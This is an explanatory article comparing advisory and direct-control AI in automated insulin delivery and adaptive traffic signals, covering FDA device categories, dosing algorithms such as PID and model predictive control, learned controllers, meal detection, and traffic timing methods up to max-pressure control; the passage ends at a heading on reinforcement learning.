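# AI that directly controls insulin pumps and traffic signals: how it works, how it fails and how it is kept safe

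## What changes when AI acts instead of advising?

An *advisory system* is software that recommends an action for a person to carry out or approve. In *direct control*, the software's output operates a physical device without a person approving each action. Artificial intelligence (AI) does both, sometimes on the same data and for the same purpose.

Automated insulin delivery and adaptive traffic signals are two working examples of direct control. In automated insulin delivery, software adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, day and night, for a person with diabetes. In *adaptive signal control*, software continually changes the timing of traffic lights in response to measured traffic. The two are useful to compare because they differ in who bears the risk. A wrong dose harms one person, who agreed to wear the device, while a badly timed signal affects everyone who reaches the junction,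 without their agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews insulin systems as medical devices, and road-engineering standards govern signals.

### The control loop

Both systems have the same four parts. A sensor takes a measurement, and the *controller*, which is software, turns it into a command. An *actuator*, such as a pump motor or the switch behind a signal lamp, carries out the command. The fourth part is the body or junction being controlled. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because the effect of each command changes what the sensor measures next, which shapes the next command. A lawn sprinkler that runs on a timer, even in the rain, is an open loop.

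Insulin is the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. People with type 1 diabetes make little or none, so they must take it. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (*hypoglycemia*), which can lead to confusion, seizures and loss of consciousness within hours, sometimes much sooner. Too little leaves glucose high (*hyperglycemia*). If the shortage lasts for hours, the body starts burning fat and acids called ketones build up in the blood, causing *diabetic ketoacidosis*, a medical emergency. Insulin delivered under the skin acts slowly. It keeps lowering glucose for several hours, and nobody can remove it. The insulin that has not yet acted is called *insulin on board*.

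Suppose that at 3 a.m. a *continuous glucose monitor* (CGM), a sensor under the skin, estimates glucose at 150 mg/dL and rising. The controller receives the reading by radio, predicts where glucose is heading, accounts for insulin still active from earlier doses, and has the pump motor deliver slightly more. This cycle repeats every five minutes, 288 times a day. In Insulet's Omnipod 5, whose algorithm received a clearance from FDA (2025), the controller is on the pump, and the user can switch it off and run the pump by hand. Omnipod 5 is a *hybrid closed loop*, meaning that the user still announces meals or doses for them, because food raises glucose faster than insulin under the skin can lower it.

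A traffic signal keeps vehicles from colliding by giving conflicting movements turns on the same piece of road. Engineers group movements that can go together into *phases*, such as both directions of the main road going straight ahead, and the signal gives each phase a green in turn. A *clearance interval* of yellow and all-red follows each green, so the junction can empty before cross traffic starts. One run through all the phases is a *cycle*, and each phase's share of the green time is its *split*.

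In an adaptive traffic system, cameras, radar or wire loops in the pavement detect vehicles. The software estimates demand on each approach, calculates that the main road needs, for example, eight more seconds of green, and sends the new timing to the roadside cabinet. The lights change accordingly, and the detectors pick up the effect on the queue. OKDiario's *California rolled out its first AI-driven highway traffic management system* (2026), which draws on guidance from the Federal Highway Administration, reports that this loop repeats every few minutes and that fewer than 1% of US junctions with signals use adaptive systems. California's transport department switched nine signals along about nine miles of Highway 68 to adaptive control on May 4, 2026, for a five-year trial.

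Feedback reaches a traffic controller much sooner than an insulin controller. A queue responds to a longer green light within a minute or two. Much of the difficulty of automating insulin comes from having to issue new commands before earlier doses have finished acting. If a dose acts for four hours, a controller that issues a command every five minutes will issue 48 of them in that time.

### Two pairs that differ in the last step

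US device rules draw a fairly clear line between insulin software that advises and insulin software that acts. FDA's *Classification of the Insulin Therapy Adjustment Device* (2018), prompted by DreaMed Diabetes' Advisor Pro, created a category, 21 CFR 862.1358, for software that uses glucose monitor data to recommend changes to a patient's insulin. The maker must not intend a device in this category for automated dosing. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), which followed a request from Tandem Diabetes Care for its Control-IQ software, set out a separate category, 21 CFR 862.1356, for devices that calculate doses and command a connected pump to deliver them. A third category, described in eCFR's *Continuous glucose monitor data management system*, covers software that only organizes past glucose readings and neither calculates doses nor recommends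 treatment.

FDA's risk lists for advisory devices and controllers overlap, since either kind of device can get the dose wrong. But the advisory list includes a person misinterpreting the results and making a poor clinical decision. The controller list instead includes loss of communication with the pump or sensor, latent software flaws, and failure to find out afterwards why the device malfunctioned. It still includes human error, in the form of failure to operate the device correctly.

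A single company can make both software that advises and software that acts. FDA (2022) cleared Insulet's SmartBolus Calculator under the advisory rule, while the company's Omnipod 5 algorithm falls under the controller rule. The distinction therefore depends more on what the software does than on the product or its maker, and someone who wears a pump may rely on advice at lunch and on direct control an hour later.

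Green Light, a Google Research project, is the traffic counterpart of the dose adviser. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the system infers a junction's existing timings from driving patterns in Google Maps, models how traffic flows through it, and looks for changes that would reduce stopping. City engineers see each suggestion on a dashboard with supporting data and accept or reject it. If they accept, they enter the change with the city's own tools, in as little as five minutes, and receive an impact report two weeks later. In Boston, engineers had applied its recommendations at 114 junctions by May 2025. City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports an average 13.5% cut in delay at the newly retimed junctions. The city is a partner in the project, but it measured the cut with an outside analytics firm, INRIX. The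 result suggests that AI can reduce delay considerably without controlling the signals.

Adaptive traffic control could use the same sensing, modeling and optimization method as a system that only advises. The only necessary difference is that it sends the new timing directly to the signals instead of showing it to a person on a dashboard.

### How much of this is AI?

The label "AI" fits some of these systems better than others. Many commercial insulin controllers run on models that engineers built by hand, writing equations for how insulin and glucose behave and adding rules and limits. Others learn part of their behavior from data. Traffic software also ranges from optimization formulas to *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller trains by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In the traffic pair above, the advisory system may well use more AI than the one that controls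 the signals.

In a discussion of safety, it makes sense for "AI" to cover the whole range of controllers, from written equations to neural networks, because they share some failures. A faulty glucose sensor misleads both kinds, and a lost radio link disables both. Learning adds its own problems. Nobody wrote down the resulting behavior, so reviewers cannot simply read it, and it may fail under *distribution shift*, when the controller meets conditions that differ from those it trained on. Hand-built controllers can also fail when their designers' assumptions stop holding, but an engineer can at least look up those assumptions.

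Regulated medicine has barely adopted *generative AI*, the technology behind chatbots. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, cites the December 2025 clearance of UpDoc, a product with a narrow language-model function under clinicians' supervision. Innolitics describes UpDoc as conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol, which may explain why the two counts differ.

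### FDA's two axes

Generative AI has nonetheless prompted FDA's most explicit attempt so far to grade software by how independently it acts. On August 18, 2026, the agency released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments due by October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy, and FDA leaves open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it.

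The framework grades a software function on two axes: its level of activity and the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of activity. The lowest is non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event. The second is information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The third is action under the supervision of a health care professional, and the highest is fully autonomous action. The harm axis runs from limited to severe.

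Neither axis determines the risk alone. FDA compares software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat with software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The activity is similar, but the stakes are much higher for the stroke. Innolitics points out that FDA also places advice on adjusting basal insulin (the steady background dose) toward the severe end, even though the software only supplies information.

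The line between advising and acting is also blurred. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that FDA treats directiveness as a continuum. Output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, and adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. FDA also asks for views on generative systems that carry out many steps by themselves, including ones that control another medical device, as a language model in charge of an insulin pump would.

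The table places the insulin and traffic systems on the activity axis. The placements are illustrative and do not come from FDA, which wrote about generative AI in medicine and has no authority over roads. The table includes two traffic products not mentioned earlier. Washington's transport department, DDOT, is using one to give its engineers performance data for more than 1,600 signals. The other, sold by the traffic-technology company Miovision (2026), generates timing plans and sends them to signal controllers once an engineer approves them.

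| Activity | Insulin | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Information, non-directive | Software that organizes past glucose readings | Washington's signal monitoring |
| Information that directs action | Dose calculator | Green Light |
| Action under professional supervision | No good fit in home use | Miovision's approved plans |
| Fully autonomous action | Automatic adjustment between meals | Adaptive signal control |

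The insulin column has a gap because FDA's third position assumes a professional. A patient or parent is usually around to watch the pump, but they are often asleep.

The insulin controller belongs near the severe end of the consequence axis. Adaptive traffic signal control is harder to place, because a green light that is ten seconds too short delays some people, while two conflicting greens can kill. Its place on the axis depends on which wrong commands can reach the lights, and that is determined more by the equipment around the software than by the software itself.

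Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA has not said how the grid maps onto the device classes in current law, I to III. The mapping is difficult because devices in the same class can differ in how actively they intervene. The insulin adviser and the insulin controller, for example, are both Class II today but have quite different positions on the activity axis.

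### What goes when the approval step goes

The most obvious loss is time to catch a mistake. A wrong recommendation has no effect until a person acts on it, which may take minutes or days, while a wrong command takes effect within one cycle of the control loop.

The error can also repeat. Suppose a glucose sensor reads 40 mg/dL too high, and one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL. With a dose calculator, a person who trusts the reading takes 0.8 units too much once, and has until the next dose to notice something odd. A closed loop acts on the same false reading every five minutes. If it keeps adjusting until the sensor shows its target of 110, true glucose settles at 110 − 40 = 70, the usual threshold for hypoglycemia, even though every part except the sensor is working as designed. In general, if the target is *r* and the sensor error is a constant *b*, the true value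 settles at *r* − *b*. This is an idealization, because real controllers limit delivery and real sensor errors drift.

If the sensor is accurate but the dosing formula is 10% too aggressive, the controller detects that glucose is starting to fall and reduces the insulin. A system that only recommends doses would not correct the error until the person next asked for advice. Direct control is therefore better than advice at correcting some mistakes, mainly those that show up in accurate sensor readings, but it is worse at handling errors in the readings themselves.

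An AI that acts also changes the data it receives. Suppose a signal controller estimates demand by counting the cars that cross the stop line. A short green on a side street lets only a few cars through, so the count stays low and the software keeps the green short, while an uncounted queue grows behind the detector. An engineer reviewing a proposed plan might check a camera or remember last week's complaints, but the controller has only the count, which its own earlier decisions helped to produce.

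Finally, designers of a direct-control system must decide in advance what happens when the software stops working, which designers of advisory systems mostly don't have to do. When an advisory system crashes, the old arrangement continues. If Green Light went offline, every signal would keep running its current plan. When a controller stops issuing commands, the pump or the signal must still do something. Continuing the last insulin rate risks hypoglycemia if the rate was high, and stopping insulin altogether risks ketoacidosis if nobody notices for long enough. Withholding insulin is itself a form of control, and FDA's *Product Classification* has a category for software that only suspends and resumes insulin according to glucose thresholds. A traffic signal that freezes holds one road on green and the other on red.

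### Advice that nobody checks

All of this assumes that the person in an advisory system does some checking, which is often doubtful. Miovision advertises that agencies can review and deploy new timing plans "in only a few clicks". Its software also offers side-by-side comparisons and reports for engineers to validate, but an engineer with forty junctions to get through may not open them. People are generally poor at checking automation that is nearly always right, so a patient who has accepted a thousand sensible dose suggestions will probably accept the next one.

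FDA shares this doubt and is considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for clinicians, since patients may be less able to judge an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) connects this to an older test in US law, based on whether a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Under that test, a dose recommended without reasons is close to a command, however the software is labeled.

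People can also make poor decisions. A study summarized on Google Research's Green Light page tracked real changes to signal plans across ten cities with more than 9,900 junctions, focusing on changes in cycle time, and found that many of the changes increased delay.

Requiring a person's approval does not make advice safe, but it does limit errors, even when the person is inattentive. A person who doses at meals acts a handful of times a day, while the controller acts 288 times. An advisory system also takes no new action when the person is absent, whereas a closed loop carries on. And each approval gives someone a chance to refuse, which matters when the advice is absurd enough for even a tired person to notice. An engineer who approves a bad timing plan without checking it puts one bad plan on the street, and Miovision's version history shows what it replaced. An adaptive controller with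 the same flaw will produce a new bad timing every few minutes until somebody or something stops it.

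## How does an automated insulin system choose a dose?

Every few minutes, an automated insulin system estimates where glucose is heading and how much insulin from earlier doses has yet to act, then decides how much more to deliver. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty comes from the inputs, because the glucose reading is slightly out of date and the pump cannot measure the insulin left in the body.

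### One cycle, from sensor to pump

The cycle begins when the continuous glucose monitor (CGM) sends a reading to the pump by Bluetooth. SmartGuard, a controller from the pump maker Medtronic, runs inside the pump's software. According to the clearance documents that Innolitics (2025) reproduces, the pump passes the reading to the controller and gets a delivery command back, so the controller has no direct link to the sensor.

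Readings jump around even when glucose is steady, so the software smooths them. One common tool is a *Kalman filter*. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviews some methods that use one. The filter blends each new reading with a forecast made beforehand, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If the forecast was 184 mg/dL, the sensor reads 196 and the two get equal weight, the filtered value is 190. Heavier smoothing gives a steadier estimate that is slower to reflect a real rise.

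The software then estimates insulin on board by adding up what remains of every earlier dose:

IOB = Σ *d*ᵢ × *w*(time since dose *i*)

Here *d*ᵢ is the size of a dose and *w* is the fraction of it still to act, which falls from 1 to 0 over several hours. If *w* fell in a straight line over four hours, a 2-unit dose from 96 minutes ago would have 1.2 units left. In practice, *w* follows a curve that varies between people and from day to day.

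The controller needs a model of the body to forecast glucose. *Operational Safety in Human-in-the-loop Human-in-the-plant Autonomous Systems* (Banerjee, Maity and colleagues, 2024) describes the body's state with three numbers: the sensor's glucose value, the insulin in the fluid between cells and the insulin in the blood. The Bergman minimal model, a standard set of equations, relates these numbers and predicts their future values.

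The simplest dose calculation uses a *correction factor*, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose. Suppose glucose is 190 mg/dL, the target is 110, one unit lowers glucose by 40, and 1.2 units from earlier doses are still active.

- Full correction: (190 − 110) ÷ 40 = 2.0 units
- After subtracting insulin on board: 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8 units
- If the controller delivers 60% of that: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 units

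The subtraction matters most because without it the person would have 3.2 units of active insulin, enough to lower glucose by 128 mg/dL to 62, which is hypoglycemia. The 60% fraction adds a safety margin, since a later cycle can add insulin but cannot remove it. On these figures, 0.48 units would bring glucose to about 123 mg/dL instead of 110.

Tandem's Control-IQ uses this 60% fraction for its automatic corrections. It gives a correction at most once an hour, and only when it predicts that glucose will be above 180 mg/dL in 30 minutes. Between corrections, it raises and lowers the basal rate.

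Finally, the controller sends the command and the pump carries it out. The FDA rule for these controllers requires commands to be "sent, received, executed, and confirmed". The controller's next estimate of insulin on board depends on that confirmation. If the pump delivers 0.48 units and the confirmation gets lost, a badly designed controller might send the dose again. If the pump fails to deliver but the controller counts the dose anyway, the controller will hold back insulin that the person needs. Even a correct confirmation shows only that the pump carried out the command. The thin tube under the skin may have come loose, and the controller would then count insulin that never entered the body.

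### Why the delays make this hard

A continuous glucose monitor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where the level typically trails blood glucose by five to ten minutes. With a ten-minute lag, the reading is 20 mg/dL too low when glucose is rising by 2 mg/dL per minute after a meal, and 20 mg/dL too high when it is falling at the same rate. A reading that is too high is more dangerous because it can lead the system to give too much insulin.

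Insulin acts even more slowly. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* puts the absorption delay at 30 to 100 minutes. A controller that looked only at the current reading would keep adding insulin throughout the delay. If it gave 0.4 units every five minutes for an hour before glucose began to fall, it would deliver 4.8 units. That would be enough to lower glucose by 192 mg/dL, which is more than the person's entire starting level if they began at 190.

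The delay also limits how aggressively any controller can safely dose. A controller that responds more strongly to each reading brings glucose down sooner, but it delivers more insulin before the sensor can show whether the earlier doses were enough. The correction factor also changes, since exercise makes people more sensitive to insulin and illness often makes them less sensitive.

### Feedback rules

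Engineers have used *proportional-integral-derivative* (PID) control for about a century, in everything from ships' steering to ovens. Applied to insulin, it sets the delivery rate *u* from the error *e*, the difference between measured glucose and the target:

*u* = *K*p × *e* + *K*i × (accumulated *e*) + *K*d × (rate of change of *e*)

The proportional term responds to how high glucose is now. The integral term adds up past errors, so if glucose stays slightly above target all night, delivery gradually increases until the gap closes. The derivative term responds to the trend, adding insulin when glucose is climbing and cutting it when glucose is falling. The three constants, written *K*, set the strength of each response.

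PID needs little computing power, and an engineer can see why it produced a given dose. Its main weakness with insulin is the integral term. After a large meal, glucose may stay high for two hours even though the pump has already delivered plenty of insulin that hasn't taken full effect. The accumulated error keeps growing during that time and raises the dose, so glucose later falls too far. Designers reduce the problem by lowering the dose to account for the estimated insulin already in the body, or by limiting how much error can accumulate.

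Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness and safety of a model predictive control (MPC) algorithm*, looked for trials of PID, model predictive control and *fuzzy logic*. Fuzzy logic replaces sharp thresholds with degrees, so a glucose reading of 175 can count as mostly normal and partly high. Its rules often resemble how a clinician would describe dosing.

### Model predictive control

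*Model predictive control* (MPC) tries out possible doses on a model of the body before delivering any. The controller forecasts the next few hours under each plan, scores the forecast and chooses the plan with the lowest score. A simple scoring formula, or *cost function*, is:

*J* = Σ (forecast glucose − target)² + *λ* × Σ (extra insulin)²

The first sum penalizes every forecast value that differs from the target. The second discourages large doses, and the weight *λ* sets how strongly. *Constraints* rule out some plans regardless of their score. For instance, a dose can't be negative or exceed the controller's delivery limit.

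Take the same person, at 190 mg/dL with 1.2 units on board. Suppose that insulin would bring glucose down to 142 over four hours without any help, and that each new unit lowers glucose by 10 mg/dL after one hour, 25 after two, 35 after three and 40 after four. These are invented but plausible numbers. With *λ* at zero, four possible doses score as follows:

| Extra dose (units) | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours | Cost |
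|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 155 | 146 | 142 | 7,945 |
| 0.8 | 162 | 135 | 118 | 110 | 3,393 |
| 1.2 | 158 | 125 | 104 | 94 | 2,821 |
| 1.6 | 154 | 115 | 90 | 78 | 3,385 |

The best dose is 1.2 units, more than the 0.8 units given by the correction formula. The formula uses only the final glucose level, while the cost function also includes a penalty for the hours glucose stays high before then. The larger dose scores better because it brings glucose down sooner, even though glucose ends lower, at 94.

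The table also shows a flaw in this cost function. Doses of 0.8 and 1.6 units score almost the same, although the larger one leaves the person at 78 mg/dL, close to hypoglycemia. The function squares the error, so it penalizes a forecast 32 mg/dL below target no more than one 32 above. Designers can correct this by penalizing low forecasts more heavily. They can also raise *λ*, for example to 1,800, which lowers the best dose to about 0.8 units. Or they can add a constraint that forbids any forecast below 100 mg/dL, which caps the dose at 1.05 units. The model of the body is the same in each case, so the doses differ only because designers weigh high glucose against low differently.

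MPC carries out only the first step of its plan. Five minutes later it takes a new reading, updates its estimates and plans again, so it corrects a somewhat wrong forecast before delivering much insulin. This works less well when the model is wrong in the same direction every time.

Many insulin controllers build on this basic scheme. *Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (Pinsker, Dassau and colleagues, 2022) tested one that was adjusted weekly using each person's data. "Zone" means the controller aims for a glucose range instead of a single number, so small movements within the range don't trigger a response. An earlier Omnipod algorithm was also a form of MPC, according to the title of *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018).

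### Controllers that learn from data

Machine learning can replace a single part of an MPC system. Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan trained neural networks on patient data to forecast glucose, then used a conventional optimizer to choose the dose. Their networks forecast upper and lower bounds as well as an average, which gives the optimizer a measure of the forecast's uncertainty.

A more radical approach trains a neural network to produce the dose itself. *MPC-guided Imitation Learning of Neural Network Policies for the Artificial Pancreas* (Chen, 2020) uses *imitation learning*, training the network to reproduce example decisions from an MPC controller. In tests on simulated patients, the networks consistently outperformed traditional MPC that had to estimate the patient's state.

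The University of Virginia, whose earlier research led to Control-IQ, tested a network of this kind in a clinical trial. Its researchers trained the network to approximate their own MPC algorithm. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) reports that 15 adults with type 1 diabetes spent two consecutive 20-hour sessions in a hotel, keeping to their normal routines as far as possible. They used the network in one session and the original algorithm in the other, in random order. Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)* lists 18 hours on the network algorithm. The trial was open label, so participants and staff knew which algorithm was running.

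The main measure was *time in range*, the share of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 mg/dL. It was 86% with the network and 87% with the original. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 2.0% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the original, and there were no serious adverse events. Given identical inputs, the two systems' insulin delivery rates differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour.

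The researchers replaced the original with the network because the network needed only a sixth of the computing, though it didn't control glucose any better. MPC has to solve an optimization problem at each step, while a trained network runs its inputs through a fixed series of calculations, which suits the small processor in a pump. Boris Kovatchev, who directs the university's diabetes technology center, also hopes that such networks will learn from the wearer's own data. The network in this trial only copied the original algorithm, and about 300 hours of use per algorithm would be unlikely to reveal a rare error in the copying.

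A later neural network is used in a system named AIDANET. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults living at home spent a week on AIDANET and a week on their usual care. Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care, but six people are too few for that difference to mean much. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* that the network took up 11 kilobytes, against about 3,500 for the previous version. When researchers replayed past data, 99% of the network's small doses came within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and the two never differed when glucose was below 70. On a five-minute cycle, the other 1% would be about three doses a day, so the size of those differences also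 matters.

Rodrigues and colleagues searched for randomized trials of AI in insulin management up to July 2026 and included only seven, several of which tested advisory systems. The evidence for learned controllers is therefore promising but very thin, and so far most of it is about networks that copy an algorithm engineers already understood.

### Why meals still need announcing

People who use a hybrid system announce a meal before eating, usually by entering the grams of carbohydrate, to give the insulin a head start on the food. The system then calculates a *bolus*, a larger dose that the pump delivers at once. Someone who needs one unit per 10 grams of carbohydrate would get 6 units for a meal containing 60 grams, more than twelve times the 0.48-unit correction above.

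If the user doesn't announce a meal, the controller has to infer it from rising glucose. Some controllers just respond to the rise. Others try to detect the meal, for example by checking whether glucose has climbed faster than a set rate for several readings in a row, and then estimate its size. Across the studies that Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed, detection took 25 to 40 minutes. At a rise of 2 mg/dL per minute, glucose would be 50 to 80 mg/dL higher by then, and the insulin would still need time to act. The system in one of the studies took 40 minutes to detect meals and kept glucose in range for less time than a hybrid system with announced meals.

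False meal detections are more dangerous than late ones. If the controller gave the person in this example 6 units for a meal they had not eaten, their glucose would eventually fall by 240 mg/dL unless they ate something. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network that caught 83.3% of meals after an average of 25.9 minutes. About one in six of its detections was false. With error rates like these, it makes sense for a controller to give only part of the estimated meal dose and wait for more readings.

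But people forget to announce meals and misjudge carbohydrates, and counting is tiring. Some systems accept rougher information. According to *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*, users of the iLet pump describe a meal as usual, larger than usual or smaller than usual for that time of day. In a trial of Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, adolescents who chose from three fixed meal sizes spent 73.5% of the time in the target glucose range, compared with 80.3% with full carbohydrate counting.

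In hybrid operation, the user and the controller both make dosing decisions. Banerjee and colleagues point out that safety analyses often treat the user's actions as random disturbances, although people act in response to their glucose levels. In one example they describe, a user sees high glucose after a meal and takes an extra bolus on top of the controller's insulin. Glucose drops too low, the user eats to recover, and the controller responds to the new rise with more insulin. The pump can include boluses it delivered in its estimate of insulin on board, but it can't count a dose the user injected with a pen unless someone enters it.

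### Trials without meal announcements

A *fully closed loop* handles meals without the user announcing them. The term describes what the user has to do, and the controller may or may not use machine learning.

*How close is fully closed loop* (2025) reports the CLOSE-IT trial, which randomly assigned 75 adults to use oref, an open-source, rule-based algorithm, either with meal boluses (hybrid) or without them (fully closed). The fully closed group took a manual dose only if glucose stayed above 270 mg/dL for more than an hour. After about five months, time in range was 66% in the fully closed group and 69% in the hybrid group, a difference of about 43 minutes a day. Many people might accept that difference if they never had to count carbohydrates. *Fully closed-loop systems* describes a much shorter trial of a related system, in which 16 adolescents averaged between 79.9% and 83.3% time in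 range whether or not they announced meals, but they used each setting for only three days at a residential camp, which is a much easier test than months at home.

*Safety and Feasibility of a Fully Automated Insulin Delivery System* (Moscoso-Vasquez, Ekhlaspour and colleagues, 2026) tested a fully closed loop in people aged 14 to 60, for five supervised days and then a week at home. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* reports that time in range rose by about six percentage points, or 1.5 hours a day, compared with usual care. People who started with a high HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, gained about 13 points.

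The results probably differ from CLOSE-IT's because the comparisons differ. CLOSE-IT compared two ways of using the same software, while this trial compared a new system with whatever people were already using, which for some was a pump without automation. Most of the improvement came overnight, when few people eat, so it is weak evidence about whether the software handles meals better than a person does. Exercise remained a problem, with 16 episodes of hypoglycemia in 82 supervised sessions. Some participants felt they had less control and flexibility.

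A more direct comparison is under way. BiotechHunter's *AIDANET At Home Study* lists a trial in which 40 participants use AIDANET for four weeks as a fully closed loop and four weeks as a hybrid. The trial is planned to finish in July 2026. UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* describes a separate study in children.

### What current products disclose

The main commercial systems remain hybrids. According to the FDA's summary, the version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm cleared on December 3, 2025 calculates *micro-boluses*, or very small doses, from current and predicted glucose. Users can choose a glucose target between 100 and 150 mg/dL; the previous version's lowest target was 110. When automation is off, the pump follows a basal program that the user has set.

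SmartGuard, cleared in August 2025, adjusts basal insulin every five minutes and can add correction boluses by itself. Its normal targets are 100, 110 and 120 mg/dL, with a temporary target of 150 mg/dL for up to 24 hours. Before automation can start, a health care provider has to help choose settings such as the carbohydrate ratio and how long insulin stays active. The pump also needs five consecutive hours of delivery history and at least two days of total daily doses. Users are still responsible for meals. A February 2026 clearance, also reproduced by Innolitics, extended SmartGuard to adults with type 2 diabetes and kept the same basic cycle.

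Neither product's summary discloses machine learning. The Omnipod 5 summary describes an "algorithmic software device". The SmartGuard summary says that the algorithm adapts continually to each person's insulin needs, but adaptation can be as simple as updating an average of recent daily doses. Innolitics refers to SmartGuard as AI in its own commentary, but notes that the documents describe no training set, which a machine-learning model would have. The summaries also omit the equations, so a patient or doctor can learn the targets and inputs from them but can't work out why the pump gave a particular dose.

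## How does software choose the timing of traffic lights?

An insulin controller chooses only the size of the next dose, while a traffic controller chooses which phase gets the next green, how long the green lasts and how to coordinate it with the other signals along the road. Simple rules already do much of this well, so a city has no reason to install a learned controller unless it outperforms them.

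### Fixed, actuated and adaptive control

*Fixed-time control* follows a plan that engineers worked out from past traffic counts. Suppose a junction has two phases and an 80-second cycle, and each change of phase takes 5 seconds of yellow and all-red. That leaves 70 seconds of green. If the main road carries twice as much traffic per lane as the side street, a simple plan gives it 47 seconds and the side street 23. Many cities switch between several plans over the day. A fixed plan can't respond to a crash or a football match, but it keeps working even if every detector at the junction fails.

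*Vehicle-actuated control* adds detectors and a few rules. A green might last at least 8 seconds, then continue for as long as cars keep arriving less than 3 seconds apart, up to 40 seconds in total. This avoids holding a green for an empty road, but the rules don't compare the traffic on one road with the traffic on another. A car every 2.5 seconds on the main road can hold the green for the full 40 seconds while a dozen drivers wait on the side street.

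Adaptive control does compare the approaches, by forecasting demand and searching for better timings. *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, a research report by Fang and Sadeh for a US Department of Transportation program, uses the same three categories.

SCOOT, an adaptive system from 1970s Britain, uses detectors further up the road to predict the queue at each stop line. It then moves each light change a few seconds earlier or later. Small steps limit the damage from one bad forecast, but the system may need several cycles to catch up with a sudden surge in traffic. SCATS, from Sydney, measures how much of each green light traffic uses and selects from a library of timing plans. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, treats each approaching group of vehicles as a job to schedule. Each junction computes its own schedule and sends its neighbors a forecast of the traffic heading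 their way.

All three are direct control, and SCOOT and SCATS were in use long before deep learning.

Much of such a system's work is interpreting detector data. Surtrac compares vehicle counts from a detector well before the junction with counts at the stop line to avoid underestimating queues. According to Fang and Sadeh, its designers accepted some overestimation because it gives the schedule spare time. Overestimating glucose would be dangerous in an insulin controller, but a green light that runs a few seconds too long mostly just delays traffic.

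Neighboring signals also have to be coordinated, because the best timing for one junction on its own can be poor for the street as a whole. The *offset* is the delay between the start of green at one junction and at the next. If two junctions are 400 meters apart and traffic moves at 50 km/h, an offset of 29 seconds lets a group of cars reach the second junction just as it turns green. Traffic in the other direction may need a different offset, and the junctions normally have to share a cycle length for the pattern to repeat.

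### What the software may change

An adaptive system can typically change the length of each green, the length of the cycle and the offset. Some systems can also change the order of the phases, although many agencies keep the order fixed because drivers come to expect it. Engineers normally decide which movements may share a phase, how long the yellow and all-red last, how short a green may be and how much time pedestrians get to cross.

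The simplest way to impose these limits is to give the software only permitted choices. Software that picks from a list of whole phases doesn't control individual lamps, so it can't command two conflicting greens. Surtrac takes its safety limits as inputs and searches for schedules that meet them. Separate hardware in the roadside cabinet guards against the most dangerous signal combinations in case the software fails.

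### Max-pressure control

*Max-pressure control* is a rule simple enough to work out by hand. A phase's *pressure* is its upstream queue (the cars waiting to go through the junction) minus its downstream queue (the cars already waiting on the road beyond). The phase with the highest pressure gets the green. Suppose 12 cars are waiting to go north-south and 4 are queuing on the road beyond, while 9 are waiting to go east-west and the road beyond is clear:

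- North-south pressure: 12 − 4 = 8
- East-west pressure: 9 − 0 = 9

East-west gets the green although its queue is shorter. Sending more cars north-south would partly move the queue to the next junction, and if the road beyond filled up, cars could get stuck in the middle of this junction.

If the east-west green lets 7 cars through, all of them stop at the next junction, and no new cars arrive, east-west pressure falls to 2 − 7 = −5. North-south pressure stays at 8, so north-south gets the next green. The full method also accounts for how fast each queue can empty and which way its cars will turn.

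The rule needs no forecast and no central computer, because each junction uses data only from the roads that touch it. In a 2013 paper that is now the standard reference, Pravin Varaiya proved that under idealized conditions the rule keeps queues from growing without limit if any timing could. The proof assumes, among other things, that roads have unlimited room for queues, which is least realistic in heavy congestion.

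Max-pressure also has practical problems. A single car on a side street has a pressure of 1 and could wait indefinitely if the main road stays busy, so designers may add a maximum wait. Frequent switching also wastes time. If the lights changed phase after every 10 seconds of green and each change took 5 seconds, the junction would spend a third of its time on yellow and red. The rule also requires a measurement of the downstream queue, which many junctions have no detector for.

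### The same task as reinforcement learning

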